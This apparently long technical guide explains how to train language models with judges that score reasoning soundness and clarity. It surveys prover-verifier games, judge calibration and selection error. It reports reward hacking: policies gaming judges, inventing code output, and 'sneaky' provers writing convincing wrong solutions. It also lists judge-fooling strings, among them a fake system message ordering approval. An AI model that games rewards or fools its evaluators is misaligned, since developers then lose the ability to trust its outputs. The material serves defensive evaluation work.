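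RLCER therefore selects criteria that predict success, which is useful for raising accuracy but not for catching right answers with wrong reasoning. To catch those, a team can apply the same idea to solutions that all have the right answer and that people have marked as sound or unsound. A criterion is worth keeping if sound solutions meet it more often than unsound ones. The inflow criterion separates A from B, but the subtraction criterion doesn't.

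## Judging whether an explanation is clear

An explanation is clear if its intended reader can follow and check it, whether or not it is correct. The best evidence on training for clarity comes from a 2024 OpenAI experiment, in which a large model learned to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the large model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. A newer method avoids that loss, although nobody has tested its solutions on people. Because a clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, it is safest to add a clarity reward only for solutions that have passed the verifier.

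### Sound but hard to read

Solution C to the tank problem is clear but wrong. Research mathematics now has examples of work that is correct but unclear. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before a complete human-readable proof existed. A month earlier, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, had thirty experts grade solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, but the project called exposition generally weak and reported that a third of that system's responses had negative average scores.

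Polished writing can still be unclear. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI-written proofs as close to flawless, but finds that the proofs often dwell on trivial points and rush or obscure the most original part. A judge that rewards fluency would score these proofs highly despite those faults.

Clarity also depends on the reader. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models' proofs were longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words, against 314 for the human ones. Li and colleagues didn't test readers, so their results don't show which style is clearer. A beginner might want every postulate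 named, while a geometer would rather see one familiar theorem. A judge's instructions should therefore name a reader, such as "a student who can multiply but hasn't worked with rates before".

### Three ways to measure clarity

| Measure | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People check the solution | Show readers equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and record their accuracy and speed | Whether readers learned anything they could use on another problem |
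| A weaker model uses the solution | See whether the model can finish a partial solution, or tell right solutions from wrong ones | Differences between that model and a person, and facts the model doesn't know |
| A judge rates readability | Give a language model a list of criteria | Gaps that a strong judge fills in without noticing |

The first measure is closest to what most teams want, but it is too slow to use on every rollout. A judge model's rating takes little enough compute to use in training, but a judge that could solve the problem unaided may not notice a missing step.

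A weaker model is more likely to get stuck at such a gap. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, showed two small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. Their main measure is

transfer utility = average over x of the weak model's accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps

Suppose a weak model solves the tank problem 20% of the time after reading a quarter of the steps, 50% after half, 80% after three-quarters and 100% after all of them. Transfer utility is the average of these four rates, 0.625. A text that opened with "the answer is 120" would score close to 1 without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the gains were spread, and repeated the analysis without excerpts that contained the answer. The ranking of models stayed broadly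 the same.

A comparison of 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic questions found that GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first for transfer utility, so an accurate model doesn't have to be hard to follow. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

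On mathematics problems, the small models also reported fewer nonexistent errors when they checked reasoning with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed. These tests used chains of thought, so the rankings may not hold for written solutions.

In the same study, the scores that two general reward models and one process reward model gave to correct solutions had almost no correlation with the solutions' transfer utility. A team therefore can't assume that a ready-made model trained to recognise good answers will also recognise text that a weaker reader can use.

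The choice of weak model matters too. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the value of a partial solution depends on the receiving model's ability, the task, and whether the model may continue reasoning or must answer immediately. On one broad set of exam questions, the receiving models did well before reading any of the solution. A team should subtract this starting accuracy, or it will credit the explanation for questions the model could already answer.

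*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses this kind of test as a training reward. The method cuts the policy's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, has another model continue, and adds a reward if that model reaches the correct answer. This could expose solution B's cancelling errors. If the cut comes just after "12 × 15 = 170", a model that correctly subtracts 60 gets 110, and B loses the reward. But B may still earn it if the cut comes after both wrong products, because the errors still cancel.

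### Training a model to write solutions that a smaller one can check

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method of training for clarity, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They define legibility by whether a reader accepts correct solutions and isn't fooled by wrong ones that look similar. The definition doesn't depend on how the model found its answer.

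The game has a large model, the prover, and a small one that estimates whether a solution's answer is correct. The paper calls the small model the verifier, but here it is called the checker to avoid confusion with the verifier in RLVR. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and training ran in rounds on grade-school word problems.

1. The checker read equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learned to score the right ones higher. It never trained on the prover's problems.
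2. The prover received a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write a correct solution that the checker would accept. In the "sneaky" role, it had to write a wrong solution that the checker would accept.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the prover in both roles against the current checker.
4. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, joined the checker's training data. Both models then restarted from their original weights for the next round.

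The errors in the solutions given to the checker thus became subtler, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a stricter checker would still accept. The reward that worked best starts from V′, which is the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions written to the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
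|---|---|---|
| Correct, with V′ above zero | +V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with V′ above zero | −V′ | +V′ |
| Correct or wrong, with V′ at or below zero | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct. In the helpful role, a correct solution that the checker rates as unconvincing gets −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average gets only −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues chose this order because training went better with it.

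Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions to test whether the benefit extended to people. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculators or scratch paper. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the game, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to check.

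The test shows that people could check school-level arithmetic quickly, but this may not be true of a proof that takes an hour to read. The test also excluded about a third of the problems, those where the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

The checker's size mattered. The method worked with checkers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training computation. With a checker ten times smaller than that range, the prover learned to write padding. In one solution, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful concepts, then answered a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". A checker as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions became hard to read. Poor tuning might explain both failures, but they are a reason to try more than one size of judge.

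### The accuracy lost and how to avoid losing it

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

Part of the loss may have occurred because the prover's solution was also its chain of thought, so the prover had to work out the answer in words that a small model could follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to rewrite the result as a readable solution.

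Kim and Lee trained a solver for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite each solution so that a small checker would accept it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, which made the checker harder to fool. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters, and the checker had 1.5 billion.

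| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system's accuracy could hardly fall. Whether the translations are clearer matters more. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them with people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done unusually badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing the solution.

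A translator can also hide how the solver reached its answer. Given solution B, it might replace the two wrong products with the right ones and present a sound derivation of 120. This would help a student, but a developer couldn't use it to judge whether the policy reasons well. A team that wants to improve the policy's reasoning should run its soundness checks on the policy's untranslated output.

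A reasoning model that writes a separate solution after its chain of thought already has some of the same freedom, which is another reason to score clarity only in the solution. Nobody has measured how much this arrangement reduces the legibility tax.

### Learning manner from human examples

Instead of describing good writing, a team can collect examples of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell human work from the policy's. The reward is

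r = v × D

where v is the verifier's result, 1 or 0, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so a habit that appears suspiciously often in the policy's work soon lowers D.

The researchers' clearest result was in bug fixing, where ordinary RLVR taught a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the tests by rewriting whole programs, despite instructions not to. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed close to human ones in size. Small edits are easier to review than new programs, so this is a kind of gain in readability, though the researchers measured edit size, not review time.

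The paper has no experiments on explanations of mathematics. Applying the method there would require human solutions that are clear to the intended reader, since a discriminator trained on terse notes would train the policy to write tersely. It would also require choosing the discriminator's input carefully. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better. For a mathematical solution, the equivalent might be a list of the steps and the reason for each.

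Training a model to judge solutions before training it to write them can also change how it writes. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then continued with ordinary RLVR. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 79.8%, compared with 76.1% after RLVR alone for the same number of steps, and its average response length was 14,800 tokens, compared with 23,400. It also used fewer words that often mark a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait".

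These results concern efficiency. Duo and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found the text easier to follow, and shorter text can be harder to use. In the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). Judging first may remove useless detours, but a team would still need to check that it doesn't also remove useful steps.

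### When clarity becomes persuasion

The main objection to a clarity reward is that it may teach a model to persuade readers whether or not its answer is right. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, mathematicians already describe AI proofs that overstate a published result or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

Kirchner and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people became worse at spotting them. The evidence from people is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired. But the small checker also became worse at spotting errors during training, and eventually scored some wrong solutions as highly as correct ones.

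Training can put some of this pressure even on a translator meant to be faithful. When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee's reward gives −2 to a translation that the checker rates as less convincing than average. With the four translations per problem that they used, a more convincing one gets no less than about −1.7. Training therefore still favours translations that are more convincing than average, though among those it favours the less convincing ones. A team with reference answers could avoid this by training the translator only on solutions that have passed the verifier.

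One reply to the objection is to measure how well readers tell correct solutions from wrong ones, rather than how often they approve. Suppose readers accept 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, their verdicts are right 65% of the time. After training, they accept 98% of correct solutions and 85% of wrong ones. A team that tracked only approval would mistake this for an improvement, but the readers' verdicts are now right only 56.5% of the time.

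Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the checker's score alone. Retraining the checker on the resulting solutions made it somewhat harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging them. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that the checker's approval is a poor training target.

Training the checker on misleading solutions is another defence. Kirchner and colleagues found that later checkers generally took longer to fool and larger ones were harder to fool, but they tested only a few kinds of attack. Most teams use a fixed judge, which isn't updated as the policy finds new ways to mislead it.

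### Criteria for a clarity score

A clarity rubric can be the same for every problem because, unlike a soundness rubric, it doesn't depend on the correct values. The judge should quote the line that breaks a criterion, as it should for soundness.

| Criterion | Meets it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every symbol and quantity has a stated meaning | "Let W be the water left, in litres" | "W = 180 − 60", with no explanation of W |
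| Each step has a reason that the named reader can check | "The leak removes water, so subtract 60 from 180" | "Combining these gives 120" |
| Each line depends only on what came before it | Works out the leak, then subtracts it | Subtracts 60 and explains two lines later where it came from |
| The difficult step gets the fullest explanation | Explains why the leak is subtracted | Spends four lines on 12 × 15 and none on the leak |
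| No sentence is padding | Stops once the answer is justified | Announces useful notation and never uses it |

The fourth criterion responds to Tao's complaint about proofs that cover the important part too quickly. He also warns that exposition can become too smooth. In human proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows the reader where to slow down, and heavy polishing removes these signals. The judge therefore shouldn't take off marks for a comment such as "this step is easy to get wrong".

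Longer reasoning is often more useful to a weaker reader, so length alone is not a precise enough test for padding. The judge can instead count a sentence as padding if the named reader could still check the solution without it.

The clarity score should also not depend on correctness. C should score as well as A on these criteria, because its wrong subtraction is as easy to follow as A's correct one. If a judge consistently rates correct solutions as clearer than equally well-written wrong ones, its clarity score partly measures correctness, and does so less reliably than the correctness reward.

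The clarity score should therefore count only when the final answer passes the verifier. Solution C then gets no reward for its clear explanation, and the policy can't make up for a wrong answer by writing well. Solution B still passes even though its products are wrong, and a clear account of them could mislead a student. A team that also has a judge of soundness should reward clarity only when a solution passes both the verifier and that judge.

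Some evidence against this restriction comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who found that training went worse when the reward counted the checker's score only if the answer suited the prover's role. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the checker could tell them apart by style without learning to find errors. That problem doesn't arise when the policy has only one role and the judge is fixed.

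The other, stronger argument is that readers need clarity most when an answer is wrong, because a clear explanation helps them find the mistake. Training under the restriction doesn't directly reward clarity in wrong solutions, though it may carry over from correct ones, since the same network generates both. A team can check this by scoring a sample of wrong solutions for clarity without using those scores in training.

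## Testing the judge before training

Before training, a team should measure how often the judge ranks a worse response above a better one, and check whether the policy already writes the kinds of responses the judge misgrades. In two 2026 experiments, these measurements predicted training results better than the judge's accuracy did. Both experiments used policies with at most 4 billion parameters, and neither tested a judge of mathematical reasoning, so they are more useful for choosing what to measure than for deciding what score is good enough.

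### Agreement with human graders

The usual test compares the judge's grades on a sample of responses with the grades people give using the same rubric. *PAPO*, which proposes a way to combine a judge's score with the correctness reward, used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and had it score each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge graded one response from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 500 competition problems. Three annotators graded the same responses without knowing the judge's scores, and their majority vote set the human grade. The judge matched that grade exactly on 91.2% of all responses and on 94.6% of the 332 with correct answers.

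Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most of the solutions were good. People gave full marks to 238 of the 332, so a judge that always returned 1 would match them 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The published grades give a kappa of about 0.87, which is high. Judges with a similar percentage of agreement can have a much lower kappa. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by AI agents, two judges agreed on 86.4% of the runs of one task, but kappa was only 0.52. Agreement between judges is also a poor substitute for human labels. In a sample of mostly difficult cases, the two judges gave the same verdict on 23, and people disagreed with 5 of those verdicts.

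High agreement with people is a poor measure of how many of the judge's penalties are deserved. Suppose 20 of 100 correct answers have unsound reasoning, and the judge flags 16 of them along with 4 of the 80 sound ones. It is right about 92 of the 100 answers, but 4 of its 20 penalties fall on sound reasoning.

The problem grows as the policy improves. If only 5 of the 100 answers are unsound and its error rates stay the same, the judge catches 4 and wrongly flags about 5 of the 95 sound ones. Agreement rises to 94%, but more than half of the penalties are undeserved. A team should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. In PAPO's sample, people gave full marks to only 4 of the 87 correct answers that the judge marked down, and found fault with 11 of the 245 that the judge gave full marks.

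Those results are good, but the judge was tested on responses from a model that hadn't trained against it. When PAPO used the judge's score as the only reward, the policy learned to game it and accuracy collapsed.

### Selection error

GRPO learns from differences between the scores of responses to the same problem, so training is affected when a judge ranks those responses wrongly, but not when it is equally harsh or generous to all of them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures wrong rankings with selection error, the probability that a judge prefers the worse of two responses whose true quality differs. Tied scores count as half an error.

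Suppose two judges score the same four responses.

| Response | True quality | Judge X | Judge Y | Advantage from true quality or X | Advantage from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +1.24 | +1.07 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.41 | −1.60 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.40 | +0.53 |

Judge X scores every response 0.2 too low, but it ranks all six pairs correctly, so its selection error is zero and training proceeds as it would with the true quality scores. Judge Y's scores are closer to the true quality on average, with a mean error of 0.175. But it ranks response 4 above responses 2 and 3, which gives a selection error of 2/6, or 0.33, and training reinforces the worst of the four responses.

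The judge that classified 92 of 100 answers correctly has a selection error of 0.125. Given one sound and one unsound answer, it ranks the unsound one higher 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2) and gives both the same verdict 23% of the time. A verifier that passes both answers has a selection error of 0.5. When true quality is only pass or fail, selection error is 1 minus the AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups.

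To estimate selection error, a team needs people to rank the responses in pairs, where both responses in a pair answer the same problem. With 200 pairs, each from a different problem, an estimate of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.04.

### An experiment in which the true reward is known

Selection error is useful only if it predicts what happens in training. This is hard to test in mathematics because no program can compute the true quality of an explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where a program can compute it. In this task, access rules determine whether an AI agent's request to use a tool is allowed, based on ten features such as the user's role and whether the data is personal. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model receives the rules, the request and the decision, then generates an explanation of the decision in two to four sentences.

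The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be removed. The true reward is then

r = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. R is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has P = 0.375 and R = 1, so it earns 0.55.

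The researchers then made seven worse versions of this reward and trained the model for 150 steps on each, while also computing the true reward. They audited each version on explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some explanations were faithful, some were incomplete, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant features. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

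| Reward used in training | Its fault | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
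| LLM judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency proxy rewards an explanation for citing enough features to determine the decision, so the model learned the safe strategy of citing nearly all of them. In the first run, the proxy score was 0.940 on new requests, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations didn't get unusually long, so a length check would have missed the padding.

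The outcome-only reward failed differently, by giving no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in most groups every explanation earned the same reward. The model's performance fell slightly below its starting point.

The one LLM judge, a Claude Haiku model, did no measurable harm. Training with it ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. Early in training its scores were well above the true ones, so the researchers expected hacking, but its low selection error was a correct sign that hacking was unlikely. The judge only had to identify which features the explanation cited, and a program calculated the reward from them. A judge that decides whether an argument is sound has more room for error.

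Arunkumar and colleagues also found that damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, was roughly

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

with β = 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which score above the truth on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They recommend choosing a pessimistic judge if a team can't have an accurate one. The table gives only weak support for this. The noisy reward was pessimistic and the recall-only reward optimistic, yet with almost equal selection errors they ended with similar true rewards. The optimistic one looks worse in the formula because it did its damage in half as many useful steps.

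The researchers ran this audit after the original training runs, so its agreement with those results is retrospective. An earlier audit gave the sufficiency proxy almost the same selection error, 0.208. When they repeated the experiment with different software and two base models, the sufficiency proxy harmed accuracy in all ten runs, significantly in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference. A team can use selection error to compare judges, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose in training.

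The evidence is also narrow. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, the task was explaining access decisions, and the original experiment tested several rewards, including the LLM judge, in only one run each. There is no established threshold for mathematics.

### Which flaws the policy will find

Selection error also depends on the responses in the test. An audit can't detect a flaw if those responses contain no example of it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show how much a missed flaw can matter. They planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems and trained two small models with it. Random errors only slowed learning. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the model learned to write code and make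 up its output.

The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the true value. Limiting these to one side of the true value halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the final result worse. For planted phrases, the error rate mattered less than how often the model already used the phrase and whether responses containing it tended to be correct.

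Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned the first of these factors into a prediction. For each flaw they calculated its exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. The judge accepts one flaw 90% of the time, but the flaw appears in only 0.2% of responses, so its exposure is about 0.5 accepted responses per step. The judge accepts another flaw only 30% of the time, but it appears in 4% of responses, so its exposure is about 3. The policy will probably exploit the second flaw first, although an audit of the judge's acceptance rates alone would rank the first as more serious.

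Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such flaws on seven judges that compared a final answer with a reference. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rarely produced any of the flaws, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them in varying amounts. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in 2.

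They also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four runs, they blocked one flaw by rule, and exposure correctly predicted which flaw would dominate next in three of them. In the other six, the policy had learned only two flaws, and the predictions from exposure were all correct.

Accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited that model in only one run. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few responses earn a reward. If the judge accepts one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about +2.6. If it accepts five, each gets about +0.8. An audit that uses only easy problems can therefore miss the most dangerous cases.

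These results cover known flaws that researchers had taught to one small policy. They also predict only the first exploit, and in some runs another flaw later took over.

Nobody has tested exposure on reasoning faults, but it is easy to calculate for them. A team can count the policy's correct answers with each kind of unsound reasoning and multiply each count by the share that the judge passes. If 12% of responses skip a necessary check and the judge passes a quarter of those, the exposure is 3 per 100 responses. If 2% contain a Miracle Step and the judge passes half of those, the exposure is 1 per 100. The team should work on missing checks first, even though the judge already catches a larger share of them than of Miracle Steps.

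### Inputs known to fool judges

Many of the flawed responses that Lyu and colleagues tested don't attempt an answer. They include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters, a claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message with an instruction to approve. A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily safe. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" as a correct answer on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5%. A specialised judge with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted each on at most 0.4%.

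A judge of reasoning also needs harder tests, because it can miss mistakes that are written fluently. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from training against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The problem is to find the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The policy correctly finds 5, 8 and 28 but adds them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge gives the solution a score of 0.82. A verifier would catch this mistake but would miss errors that cancel out, like those in solution B.

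A team can make such tests from solutions that people have already marked as sound.

| Change to the solution | Desired result |
|---|---|
| Replace everything with "{" or "Thought process:" | Lowest score |
| Add a note that the solution has been verified | No change |
| Change one intermediate number but keep the final answer | Lower score |
| Remove a necessary check, such as x ≠ 0 | Lower score |
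| Cut the solution off halfway | Lower score |
| Move the reference solution after the response in the prompt | No change |

Truncated solutions are worth testing because one of Wang's judges, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted 97% of wrong answers that had hit the length limit. On the last test, PAPO's judge gave the same score to 326 of 332 responses after the order changed. The edited solutions also provide pairs with a known ranking for measuring selection error.

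### What the judge should see

A judge of reasoning should usually see the problem, the response and at least one reference solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a judge's grades with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the judge overscored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 16 involved proofs that were presented in a sophisticated way but had fundamental logical errors.

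A reference solution can also make up for a weaker judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 Olympiad proofs that experts had graded. With a reference solution, cheap judges were as accurate as the best available models at deciding whether a proof passed. Earlier work without references had found them about 10% less accurate.

A reference answer alone helps less if the judge reads only responses that have passed the verifier, because they all have the right answer whether or not their reasoning is sound. A reference solution also supplies the intermediate values, but the judge may then mark down valid solutions that use another method. *RefGrader* (2025) found that grading improved substantially when the judge had several reference solutions and worked in stages, partly because it could then give fair credit to different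 approaches. A team's test set should include correct solutions that use unusual methods.

Two studies gave the judge no reference and reached opposite results. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, using the judge's assessment of the answer as the only reward. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Wherever Wang measured it, the judge accepted more answers as training went on. By the end, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted at least three-quarters.

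*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reported more success. Training with its judge raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, about the same as training on the answer key (76.9%). The judge had about 27 billion parameters, compared with at most 8 billion for Wang's, but the problems and training settings also differed, so size may not fully explain the better result. The result also comes from a company's study of its own model, with one run per reward. Both studies tested judges of final answers, so they provide better evidence about training without a verifier than about adding a judge to one.

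### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their judge's raw probability p with two numbers, a and b, fitted to labelled responses:

calibrated score = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With their values, a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.71. They used 1,024 labelled responses for training, though about 100 were enough in their other tests.

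During training, the judge's scores differed from the true success rate by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same base model but without special training for such decisions. Both judges had gone through the same adjustment. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge was 1.3 points more accurate, which is within the noise for a single run.

The adjustment itself may not bring a large gain, because it never changes the order of two scores as long as *a* is positive, so selection error stays the same. Calibration matters more when a team uses a cut-off, such as penalising only solutions that score below 0.3, or a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a rubric with a few levels, the equivalent test is to compare each score with the average human grade. PAPO's judge did well on this test, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 corresponding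 to average human grades of 0.05, 0.51 and 0.98.

A judge calibrated on one set of problems may be poorly calibrated on another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that their policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. They suggest refitting the two numbers on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. In a separate test on programming, refitting with 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

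### Judge size and cost

The evidence on judge size is mixed. Wang found that, within each of three model families, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but how much it fooled judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters varied greatly between families. PAPO's policy reached 54.7% on a set of Olympiad problems with a 120-billion-parameter judge and 51.3% with a 20-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge also used a more detailed rubric, so its size may not explain the whole gain.

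Other experiments found that small judges work well with explicit criteria. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains a model to write its own rubrics, compared judges from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones did much better on a benchmark for judges, but the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy, which averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for policies trained with larger judges. Larger judges may be able to work with vague criteria, so training does less to push the model towards precise ones. This explanation wouldn't apply to a fixed rubric.

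*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state instead of having the model write a verdict. A policy trained with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a rubric score of 0.643 on science questions. A policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts reached 0.594, and that judge took 10.7 times as long to score the responses. A probe gives no explanation, so a team can't read why it rejected a solution.

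The compute time depends on how many responses the judge reads. PAPO's larger judge ran on eight GPUs and handled 9.4 responses a second, or about 0.85 GPU-seconds per response. A training step had 1,024 responses, so judging all of them would take 109 seconds. Judging only those with the right answer would take 54 seconds if half were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge used one GPU and took about 0.57 seconds per response, which came to 146 seconds of a 340-second step.

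Using an outside service as the judge can make a run much slower. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the run with an LLM judge took 16.2 hours, mostly spent waiting for replies, while the other runs took about 75 minutes each. A team can limit the delay by measuring selection error for two or three judges on the same pairs, then choosing the fastest one whose error isn't clearly higher than the others'.

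## Combining the judge's score with the correctness check

Adding a judge gives every rollout two scores, but GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout. The best-tested way to combine them uses the judge's scores only to compare correct answers with one another, and uses only the verifier's score for wrong answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on Olympiad problems by 5 points, while multiplying the two scores raised it by only 0.4 points with the same judge. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from policies with at most 14 billion parameters.

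### Four rules applied to the tank solutions

In the formulas below, v is the verifier's result (1 or 0), q is the judge's score and λ is the judge's weight. N(x) is GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean from x and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training on the verifier alone uses N(v). For solutions A to D, v is 1, 1, 0, 0 and q is 1, 0, 1, 0. C's q is 1 because the judge misses its wrong subtraction.

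| Rule | Advantage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with λ = 0.5 | N(v + λq) | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Product | N(v × q) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Separate normalisation over the whole group | N(v) + N(q) | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Separate normalisation, judge among correct answers only | N(v) + N_correct(q) | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

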